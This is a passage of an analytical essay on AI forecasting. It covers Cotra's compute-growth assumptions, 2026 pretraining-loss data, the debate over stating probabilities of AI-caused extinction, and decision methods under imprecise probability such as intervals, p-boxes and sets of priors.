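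But a distribution would not have been enough by itself. Suppose Cotra had used the range of 13 to 36 months that Christiano took from the older study, which is growth of 1.3 to 1.9 times a year. With physical computation growing 2.8-fold a year, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 17 to 22 years. The measured growth rate of 3.0 is well outside the range of 1.3 to 1.9. In a formal sensitivity analysis with those bounds, algorithms would have appeared to matter little. To avoid the error, Cotra would have needed a much wider range than the published evidence supported, and would have had to justify it by pointing out that there were only a few studies and none measured the right thing.

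The least charitable explanation is that the inputs drifted towards a date that would not embarrass Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaking foundation where Cotra worked. In 2020, a date in the 2050s was easier to defend than one in the early 2030s. The known errors in the growth rates all made the date later, which supports this explanation. But three independent errors, each equally likely to go either way, would all go the same way a quarter of the time. Cotra also published her reasons for slowing the rate down and invited readers to disagree. A better test would be to compare the inputs forecasters choose before they can see the resulting date with the inputs chosen by people who can see it.

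The record so far provides good evidence about the growth rates, which people have measured since 2020, but very little about the anchors. Training runs had passed the lifetime anchor by 2023 without producing transformative AI, which rules out that anchor, but it had a weight of only 5%. Nobody has trained a system with anything like 10³⁵ FLOP, even in effective compute, which at 10.7-fold growth had reached about 10²⁹ by 2026.

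The anchors cover so many orders of magnitude that almost any arrival date for transformative AI in the next fifteen years would match one of them. An arrival around 2030 therefore won't show that the forecast had the right requirement and the wrong growth rate, even though it will look that way. An early arrival also wouldn't prove Yudkowsky right about the method, since he didn't offer a competing estimate of the requirement that we could check.

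### The pretraining results of 2026

Data published in November 2026 make it harder to defend any constant growth rate. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

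*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Under the usual scaling laws, the loss has a floor, and each doubling of effective compute removes a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to it. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the loss should therefore fall more and more slowly. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute added each year has to rise at least sevenfold, which is different from effective compute itself growing sevenfold.

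What this implies depends on how fast OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining was growing before. If it was growing tenfold a year, it would now be growing at least ten-million-fold a year, which is not believable. If it was growing by only 50% a year, it would now be growing about 17-fold a year.

The slower starting point fits the record better. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Nearly all of the improvement in the slow period therefore came at the start, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, OpenAI has been catching up and the pace should slow again, but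 if AI systems are now speeding up the research itself, the pace should continue. The next few models will help show which explanation is right.

Part of the break could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into pieces, starting with GPT-4o in 2024. If the published figures don't correct for this, they may understate progress in 2024 and exaggerate the contrast with 2026.

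Loss leaves out the later stages of training too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Models with similar loss can therefore differ greatly in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) compared reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did for the best downloadable reasoning models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%).

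The reverse can also happen. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of capability show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that on one of these indices OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up once by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. A forecaster who fits one line to the whole industry averages over these speedups and can mistake one company's speedup for a general trend.

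A constant rate can still be a reasonable summary of the past. Between 2020 and 2026, growth of 10.7 times a year would have covered 6.2 of the twelve orders of magnitude. But we can't assume that this rate will continue for the other 5.8. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, whereas limits on chips and electricity could slow growth.

| Growth in effective compute after 2026 | Years to cover the remaining 5.8 orders of magnitude | Date |
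|---|---|---|
| Falls to 3.6 times a year | 10.5 | 2036 or 2037 |
| Stays at 10.7 times a year | 5.7 | 2031 or 2032 |
| Doubles in orders of magnitude, to about 114 times a year | 2.8 | 2028 or 2029 |

Faster growth also means that an error in the requirement shifts the date less. An error of one order of magnitude shifts it by 1.8 years in the first row, one year in the second and less than six months in the third.

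## Declining to give a number

Cotra had an estimate for every input to her forecast, and its date still looks about twenty years too late. Estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction rest on much less evidence, yet the public now hears them regularly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) traces this to September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives and drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published the same day, states that there is no scientific way to work out these odds.

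Some people conclude that nobody should give a number, but they can mean different things by this. They may think that a probability for a unique event is meaningless, or that it has a meaning but nobody can know it well enough to use it. Or they may accept such numbers in private decisions and object only when a government relies on them to restrict what people do.

### Does the number mean anything?

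In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. A die has a known chance of landing on six because its faces are alike, and an insurer can learn the chance of a fire from the records of similar buildings. A business decision is often too unusual for either method. Knight still expected people in business to make estimates and act on them, and he thought profit was the reward for doing this well.

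John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921, that many probabilities have no numerical value and that some can't even be ranked against each other. In a 1937 article he wrote that "we simply do not know" the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. He added that people have to act anyway, and so behave as if they had weighed each outcome by its probability.

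The usual answer to Keynes comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed in 1926 that a probability measures how strongly a person believes something, and that bets reveal it. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but a choice between precautions can also reveal the strength of a belief. Suppose you could remove either the risk of extinction from AI this century or a 1 in 1,000 risk of an equally deadly asteroid. If you would rather remove the AI risk, you are treating it as larger than 1 in 1,000. Repeating the choice with other asteroid risks narrows the number down, though some people will have no firm preference across a wide range.

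This gives the number a meaning, but it doesn't make the number accurate. Most of the current debate is about accuracy.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the 2024 essay discussed in the first section, is by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They largely agree with Scott Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events. They object that the existing estimates for AI have no good basis, but accept that this could change.

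They imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Anyone would ask for evidence, and they think a forecaster can give a sceptic only three kinds.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the past records of similar drivers, and using a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For political events, the comparison is looser. Greece leaving the euro would have been the first exit of its kind, but one could compare it with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. People have compared extinction from AI with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

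Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Researchers can extrapolate in a similar way from the catalogue of terrorist attacks, but they have no theory comparable to the physics of impacts to support the result. For AI, the nearest thing to a theory is a forecast based on the brain's computing power. Even if the forecast were right, we would only learn when AI might become capable enough, not whether people would lose control of it.

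Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their answers differ by orders of magnitude. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The written explanations contained speculation about how an AI might take over, but almost no quantitative models.

The essay argues that a good track record is limited evidence of good judgement about AI, because skill at predicting elections might not carry over, scores barely change when forecasters exaggerate small risks, and forecasts for 2100 take too long to check. Organizers can instead reward forecasters for predicting each other's answers, as they did in the tournament. This avoids the wait, but once the medians are public, the easiest way to win next time is to stay close to them.

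The claim about past cases is too strong. One reader of AI as Normal Technology, the authors' newsletter, suggested a comparison with encounters between human societies that had very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. The analogy is loose, but it gives some reason to take the risk more seriously. The essay itself calls the lack of a reference class a matter of degree. The main difficulty is that people can choose between comparisons that imply very different risks, and they have no basis for preferring one over another.

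Estimates that differ by orders of magnitude can still be useful for a decision if they all fall on the same side of the threshold where the choice changes. In Example B that threshold is 1 in 10,000, so the experts' 0.25% and 12% lead to the same choice. The superforecasters' estimates are less useful there, because the lowest quarter were close to zero and may fall below the threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI could transform the world are more likely to work on it, and in some circles a high P(doom) has become a way to signal membership. Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the scoring rules. The logarithmic score penalizes underestimates most heavily, so a forecaster who is unsure of a small probability does best to choose a number towards the upper end of their range.

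The first two reasons are plausible, but the third is not a bias that should worry a decision maker. With the log-uniform prior of Example B, the answer with the best expected score is the mean, about 1 in 1,400, which is 72 times the median. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that the score rewards the mean, and suggests that the median may be closer to what the forecaster believes. But the operator should use the mean to decide whether to buy the precaution.

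### How many questions would expose an exaggerator?

The essay supports its claim about scores with a thought experiment. One forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters answer different questions. Each has to answer on the order of a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better. The essay concludes that exaggerating small probabilities in this way is "simply empirically undetectable".

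These figures leave out constant factors. Including them gives about 2 billion and 2 trillion, so the essay doesn't overstate its case, given its assumptions. But the numbers are this large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions. Each forecaster's score then depends heavily on which of their events happen to occur, and this luck affects scores far more than the 1% floor does. Tournaments give everyone the same questions, so most of the luck cancels out.

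We can calculate how much this helps. Call the floor ε. When the true probability is above ε, both forecasters give the same answer and get the same score, so those questions can't separate them. When it is below ε, the perfect forecaster gains an average of ε/4 per question with the logarithmic score, and the variance of the gain is also about ε/4. After n of these questions, the perfect forecaster's average lead is nε/4, with a standard deviation of √(nε/4). For a 95% chance of being ahead, the average lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

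n = 1.645² × 4/ε ≈ 11/ε

With a floor of 1%, that is about 1,100 questions. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only a fraction ε of the questions fall below the floor, so the forecasters need 11/ε² questions in total, or about 110,000. For the Brier score, the constant is 8 instead of 11.

| Questions needed to expose a floor of 1% | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
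| Different questions, true probabilities from 0 to 1 | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same questions, true probabilities from 0 to 1 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The formula approximates the lead with a bell curve, which makes the figures for shared questions somewhat too low. A more exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 1,400 questions in the last row instead of 1,100.

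The last row can be understood without a scoring rule. If 1,100 events have true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, five or six of them should happen, but a forecaster who says 1% every time expects 11.

So a large forecasting site could catch someone who never goes below 1%, but catching someone with a lower floor takes more questions. In the tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was 1 in 5,000. Catching a forecaster who never goes below that would take about 54,000 questions, all with true probabilities under 1 in 5,000. The superforecasters' median was one in a million. With that as the floor, it would take about 11 million questions, and the essay's objection applies fully.

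Real forecasters would be harder to separate than these two, because they disagree about much more than small probabilities and because events are often related. A perfect record on 1,100 unlikely events in politics or business wouldn't prove that someone can judge the risk from AI. But the calculation shows that the essay's enormous figures are a poor reason to give up on testing forecasts near 1%.

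### Choosing without a number

Suppose the operator in Example B agrees with all of this and declines to estimate the chance of disaster. The operator still has to buy the precaution or go without it. If the goal is to minimize average cost, going without it makes sense only if the chance is below 1 in 10,000. An operator who goes without it is therefore acting as if the chance were below that, without having to defend the assumption.

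Refusing to give a number can also lead to the opposite choice, depending on what happens when nobody can prove anything:

| The rule when nobody can defend a number | What the operator does | When this minimizes average cost |
|---|---|---|
| The activity may go ahead unless someone shows that it is dangerous | Goes without the precaution | The chance of disaster is below 1 in 10,000 |
| The activity must have the precaution unless someone shows that it is safe | Buys the precaution | The chance of disaster is above 1 in 10,000 |

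A company usually can't sell a new medicine until trials have shown that it is safe and effective, but it can release most software without asking anyone. Refusing to quantify therefore favors whichever default is already in place, which for most AI development is to go ahead.

Several readers of AI as Normal Technology made a related objection, that doubt about the risk also weakens the case against restricting AI. The 2024 essay says that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, the readers asked, how can anyone know that restrictions are likely to increase it? A partial answer is that people can know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. A driver can know that a seat belt reduces the risk of death without knowing what that risk is. But the effect of restricting AI is much less clear than the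 effect of a seat belt, so the essay's own claim needs the same scepticism.

Narayanan and Kapoor also find it hard to avoid numbers. Their essay describes how Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They use this to show that people interpret the same number in very different ways, which is a fair point. But they add that 15% is about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimistic, which puts their dividing line at around 1 in 7,000. This is a threshold, not an estimate of the risk, but a reader learns more from it than from the word "optimist".

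In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project argues against inaction and accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of treating deep uncertainty about a danger as proof of safety. Its example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described one camp that extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a disaster, and another that distrusted the extrapolation because most alarming scenarios don't come true. The AI Futures Project thinks governments should have acted on the first camp's view without waiting for certainty.

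The COVID-19 example is weaker than it looks, because epidemiologists had earlier pandemics to study, a theory of how infections spread, and daily data to test it on, none of which exist for extinction from AI. A government could have met Narayanan and Kapoor's standard and still acted early. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that it picked an alarm that proved justified, while others, such as the fear of Halley's Comet in 1910, did not.

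A reader of the newsletter offered a better test by changing the alien example. Suppose we learn from a reliable source that aliens will arrive in twenty years, but nothing about what they want. We would have no past cases, no useful theory and no way to check anyone's forecast, but hardly anyone would say that governments should do nothing. In the essay's version, there is no reason to think that aliens are coming at all. So part of the disagreement about AI is whether very powerful systems are coming, and people can gather evidence on that even if they can't estimate the chance of extinction.

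### What a stated number makes possible

Someone who gives a number can be held to it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. We can score that forecast and compare it with others. A commentator who wrote that an invasion was a real possibility could have claimed to be right whether or not Russia invaded.

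Giving numbers also exposes contradictions. Suppose an official puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. The official also sees a 1% chance that AI will help someone shut down the national power grid, and would raise the extinction estimate to 1 in 1,000 if that happened. These figures can't all be right, because the attack alone contributes 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the supposed total. If the official had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worrying", nobody could have found the mistake.

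Accountability is a weaker argument for forecasting extinction itself, because if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts that understated the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effect on jobs, but point out that even these can mislead. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed. But the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, which they think is weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers.

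Scoring people on milestones might also not show whom to trust about extinction, just as the tournament's short-term questions didn't.

One of the newsletter's readers pointed out another problem with a single P(doom). A policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a forecast of the overall risk doesn't show. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for the Earth, people would try to deflect it, and a forecast that took this into account might be close to zero even though the asteroid still needed to be deflected. Forecasts of extinction from AI usually include whatever precautions the forecaster expects people to take, so two people with the same 5% may disagree completely about how dangerous AI would be without those precautions.

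The reader went too far in concluding that this makes probabilities useless for AI, on the grounds that companies work on making their systems reliable anyway, so there is no clear case without precautions to compare with. Forecasters can give one probability with a particular law in place and another without it. The policymaker needs the difference between them, though it will usually be even harder to estimate than the total.

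### Reasons that other people can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using these numbers in public policy would hold even if some forecasters were fairly good. They argue that a forecaster who offers odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation, because people can ignore the odds, whereas they can't ignore a law. The essay defends a view of liberal democracy in which a state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A company that wants to release an open model, which anyone can download and modify, could fairly object to being stopped by somebody else's guess.

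This is also why the essay looks for reasons the estimates may be too high and sets aside reasons they may be too low. It argues that people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. Anyone who someday used low estimates to justify restrictions would bear that burden too.

A burden of proof can change the answer in Example B even if everyone agrees about the risk. Suppose a government is deciding whether to force the operator to buy the precaution. Because it is reluctant to use force, it counts each dollar of compulsory cost as k dollars. The threshold then rises from 1 in 10,000 to k in 10,000. The log-uniform prior gives an average chance of disaster of about 7.2 in 10,000, so the government should require the precaution only if k is below 7.2. If it sets k at 10, it should not require the precaution, even though an operator with the same prior should buy it voluntarily.

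A person can consistently act on a probability in private and refuse to base a law on it. A court does something similar when it acquits a defendant who is probably guilty. It finds that the evidence isn't strong enough to justify punishment, not that the defendant is innocent.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to k. When they restated their position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they wrote that it is unclear how to quantify what is lost by violating a principle like this one. But they don't treat the principle as absolute. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (same institute, May 2026), they describe an intervention as extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who wouldn't be directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws.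 The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification needs to be. This is a sliding scale, and k is one way to put numbers on it.

The principle is harder to apply when an activity endangers people who never agreed to it. If the disaster in Example B would destroy only the operator's own property, leaving the operator alone is easy to defend. If it would kill the neighbours, they can also ask for a justification they could reasonably accept, and "nobody can prove this is dangerous" may not satisfy them. Extinction from AI would affect everyone. Whether a government permits the risk or restricts companies, it imposes something on people who object, so the burden of proof shouldn't fall entirely on one side. How to divide it is an ethical question that better forecasts won't answer.

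The AI Futures Project adds that Narayanan and Kapoor don't hold their own concerns to the same standard. They worry that AI will erode social trust and entrench discrimination, but nobody has a precise model of those risks either, and people disagree about what the state should do about them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that earlier technologies disrupted societies in similar ways, so there are at least some past cases to learn from, but they would still need to explain how much evidence is enough.

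### Risks that might be zero

The 2025 essay also gave a new reason to treat AI takeover differently, which is that the risk is "speculative". Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might really be zero and research could show this, and they include catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that its makers didn't intend. Early that year, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It either was or wasn't on course to hit, and further measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade, where most of the uncertainty comes from how unpredictable events are, so more observation wouldn't remove it.

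The AI Futures Project thinks the distinction is mistaken. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would put nuclear war at 0% or 100% too. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, though less than about AI. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold.

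The distinction is close to the one between ignorance and chance in the first section. It is useful for some purposes, but it isn't a reason to discount a risk. The two operators in that section both faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster on a single run, even though one of them thought the activity might be perfectly safe. Ignorance does give a reason to investigate before taking a precaution, as long as the investigation will finish in time. Astronomers had seven years to track YR4. Whether AI researchers have that long depends on how fast AI improves, which is one of the most uncertain quantities in this debate.

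### Policies that don't depend on the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their view of the probabilities. *At a glance*, a guide to their work with entries up to August 2026, still lists the 2024 essay as foundational. They have since developed an alternative to weighing costs against benefits. They want governments to choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, likewise tells policymakers that they don't have to ask experts for probabilities.

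This works for a surprising number of policies. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with some of the *AI 2027* authors, whose widely read scenario has AI becoming superintelligent within a few years. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both sides want AI developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test their systems, and governments to protect whistleblowers and hire more technical experts. Both also think today's AI systems shouldn't control critical infrastructure by themselves. The two sides would give very different probabilities of catastrophe, but they can support these policies without agreeing on a number.

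The method stops working when a policy helps in one future and does harm in another. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that its own recommendation, promoting competition and open models, has this problem. The policy would spread the benefits of an ordinary technology and help people defend themselves against misuse, but it might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The essay also says the consequences of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size, and that limiting access to powerful AI "might" make catastrophic risks worse. The 2024 essay said restricting AI development was likely to increase them.

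Suppose a policy of this kind brings a benefit of 1 unit if AI remains an ordinary technology and a loss of 1,000 if it doesn't. On average it does more good than harm only if the chance of the bad case is below about 1 in 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously for now and be ready to change course. That advice makes sense if the danger is unlikely enough, or if governments would notice it early enough to reverse the policy, but both conditions require a judgement about probability.

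## Working with ranges and sets of probabilities

Someone who can't defend a single probability may still be able to defend a range, or a set of distributions that all fit the evidence. Several methods accept this weaker input. But they often return a range that supports either choice, so the decision maker needs another rule for choosing.

### Intervals

Interval analysis needs only a lowest and a highest value for each input. From these, the analyst finds the lowest and highest outputs that any combination of inputs can produce. Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate of brain compute and the range of 0 to 20 years for Example A with uncertain growth were both calculated this way.

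If the input bounds are right, the true output must lie within the calculated range. But that range can be wider than necessary when the same input appears twice in the formula. Suppose a probability p lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and a formula contains p(1 − p). Treating p and 1 − p as separate intervals gives 0.05 to 0.45, although the product can only lie between 0.09 and 0.25.

In Example B, the chance of disaster lies between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100, so the expected loss is between $100 and $100 million. The precaution costs $1 million, which falls within that range, so we can't tell from the interval alone whether the precaution is worth buying. We could tell only if the whole interval lay above or below 1 in 10,000, the probability at which the expected loss equals $1 million.

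### Probability bounds

People often know more about a quantity than its upper and lower bounds, but not enough to choose a distribution. Scott Ferson, a risk analyst, has developed methods for this situation that use a probability box, or p-box, which consists of two curves. For every value x, the curves show the lowest and highest probability that the quantity is at most x, given the available information. An interval is a special case of a p-box, and so is an ordinary distribution, for which the two curves coincide.

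Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, describe five ways to build one:

- Assume the shape of the distribution but leave its parameters uncertain.
- Calculate the quantity from others that are easier to estimate.
- Update a whole class of priors on the evidence.
- Work out what a few known facts, such as the median, rule out.
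- Use measurements, with allowance for their errors and for small samples.

They consider the last two the most objective, and say assuming a shape is probably the easiest way and the hardest to defend. The analyst then runs the boxes through the model, using arithmetic similar to interval arithmetic, and gets a p-box for the output.

Suppose a forecaster knows only the bounds in Example A and the median requirement, 100,000. The chance of success could then be anywhere from 0 to 50% within four years, and from 50% to 100% within six years. The log-uniform prior's answers of 40% and 60% fall within these ranges, but so do many others.

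Knowing the median doesn't settle Example B either. If the median chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000, the mean can still be anywhere from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 200. It is lowest when half the probability is at the bottom of the range and half at the median, and highest when half is at the median and half at the top.

Information about the top of the range is more useful. Suppose the operator will say only that there is at least a 10% chance that the risk is above 1 in 1,000. The mean is then above 1 in 10,000, so the precaution is worth buying whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Justifying a decision not to buy it requires a much stronger claim. Even an operator who is 99% sure that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 can't rule out a mean above the threshold, because the remaining 1% of the probability might all be on a risk of 1 in 100.

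The same approach works when nobody knows how the inputs depend on each other, and a later report from Sandia National Laboratories reviews methods for that case. In the earlier example, each of five safeguards has a failure chance that is log-uniform between 0.01 and 1. If those chances may be related in any way, the mean chance that all five fail lies between 1 in 100,000 and 4.3%. The mean is highest when the chances all rise and fall together, and lowest when high values for some always come with low values for others, so that their product never changes. Assuming independence gives a single value, 4.6 in 10,000, within a range that spans more than three orders of magnitude.

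### Sets of priors

Imprecise probability represents a belief as a set of probability distributions. Its best-known account is a 1991 book by the statistician Peter Walley. The analyst chooses every distribution that seems compatible with the evidence, updates each one separately when new evidence arrives, and reports the lowest and highest probabilities they give an event, called its lower and upper probabilities. Walley explained the lower probability as the most you would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the event happens. The upper probability is 1 minus the lower probability that the event doesn't happen.

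A set of probabilities is useful because a single number doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (Lawson, 2026) compares a coin that came up heads in about half of a hundred flips with a match between two obscure teams. A forecaster might say 50% for both.

People's choices often reflect the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests the opposite. No single probability for blue fits both choices, but a set of probabilities from 0 to 2/3 can, if people prefer bets whose odds they know.

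In Example B, suppose the operator accepts a log-uniform prior with a lower bound of 1 in 100 million, but thinks the upper bound could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The mean chance of disaster then ranges from 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁴. This range still includes the threshold, so some priors in the set favour the precaution and others don't.

The set of priors gives the operator a more useful answer than the bare interval. Buying is worthwhile under every prior in the set if the price is below about $870,000, and under none of them if it is above $7.2 million. Between those prices, the answer depends on the prior. With the bare interval, the range of prices without a clear answer is $100 to $100 million.

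As before, the lower bound affects the mean much less than the upper bound does. With an upper bound of 1 in 100, moving the lower bound from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a trillion only reduces the mean from 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁴.

### Sets that never learn

A very wide set may stay just as wide whatever evidence arrives, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose the operator's set contains every possible distribution over chances of disaster between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100 per run. One of these distributions puts all its probability on 1 in 100. If the activity then runs 10,000 times without a disaster, that distribution doesn't change, because updating on evidence can't give probability to a value that had none. The same is true of the distribution that puts all its probability on 1 in 100 million. So the means still range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100, although 10,000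 safe runs would be nearly impossible if the chance were 1 in 100.

The smaller set of log-uniform priors learns quickly from the same evidence:

| Set of priors | Mean chance of disaster before | After 10,000 safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every distribution in the range | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100 |
| Log-uniform, upper bound between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | 1 in 11,500 to 1 in 1,400 | About 1 in 86,000 |

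All the log-uniform priors now give results within a small fraction of a percent of each other, and under each one the precaution is not worth buying. The priors differed only at high values, which the safe runs made very unlikely.

This supports Walley's reply that a completely uninformative set is a trivial model and that sets close to it can still learn. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem is more general, while Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of sets avoids it. Another proposal is to drop any prior that gave the evidence an extremely low probability. This would exclude the prior that was certain of 1 in 100, which gave the 10,000 safe runs a probability of about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Nobody has yet settled how low is too low, but the operator can exclude this prior without a general threshold.

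Still, the reply makes the method less appealing. To learn anything, the operator must exclude distributions that the initial evidence did not exclude, which requires the kind of judgement the set was meant to avoid.

### Information that seems harmful

Evidence can also make a range wider. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, someone paints over both sides of a fair coin so that you can't tell which is heads. They then take a statement you know nothing about and write it on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Before the toss, your probability of heads is exactly 50%.

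The coin lands with the statement facing up. This is heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false, so your probability of heads is now the same as your probability that the statement is true, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The range would have been just as wide if the denial had landed facing up, so you knew before looking that your precise probability of heads would be replaced by this range.

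This can affect decisions. Suppose a bet wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Before the coin lands, the bet is worth $2.50 on average. After looking, a person who judges bets by the worst probability in the set would turn it down. That person should be willing to pay up to $2.50 not to look, whereas someone with a single prior never loses on average by looking at free information.

Defenders reply that each prior in the set is updated correctly. The side facing up is evidence about heads, unless you thought the statement exactly 50% likely to be true, and the priors differ on whether it makes heads more or less likely. The two possible results also leave you with different sets of probabilities, even though the range for heads is the same in both. This explains why the range widens, but the widening is still a drawback. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and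 Steele have shown that only part of the usual result about the value of information holds for sets of probabilities. An operator with a set of priors therefore can't assume that another test will help, and should first work out what each possible result would do to the range.

### Sets that allow everything

If some priors in a set favour an option and others oppose it, the most permissive rule allows either choice. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga objected that this can permit obvious mistakes. Suppose you are offered two bets on a coin whose bias is completely unknown. One wins $15 on tails and loses $10 on heads, and the other wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Each bet could be worth anything from −$10 to $15 on average, so the rule lets you refuse either one. It also lets you refuse both, even though taking both guarantees a $5 gain.

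Elga claimed that no rule for sets of priors could avoid this, but accepted that he was wrong after others found one. Bradley and Steele point out that the rule has odd consequences in other cases, and argue that merely permitting someone to refuse both bets is acceptable. Defenders also see nothing wrong with a theory that sometimes leaves two options unranked, because the evidence may not support a ranking.

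That is a good reason to use the set to describe what the operator knows. But the operator can't decide from the set alone whether to spend the $1 million, so many people who work with ranges add a separate rule for decisions.

### Minimax regret

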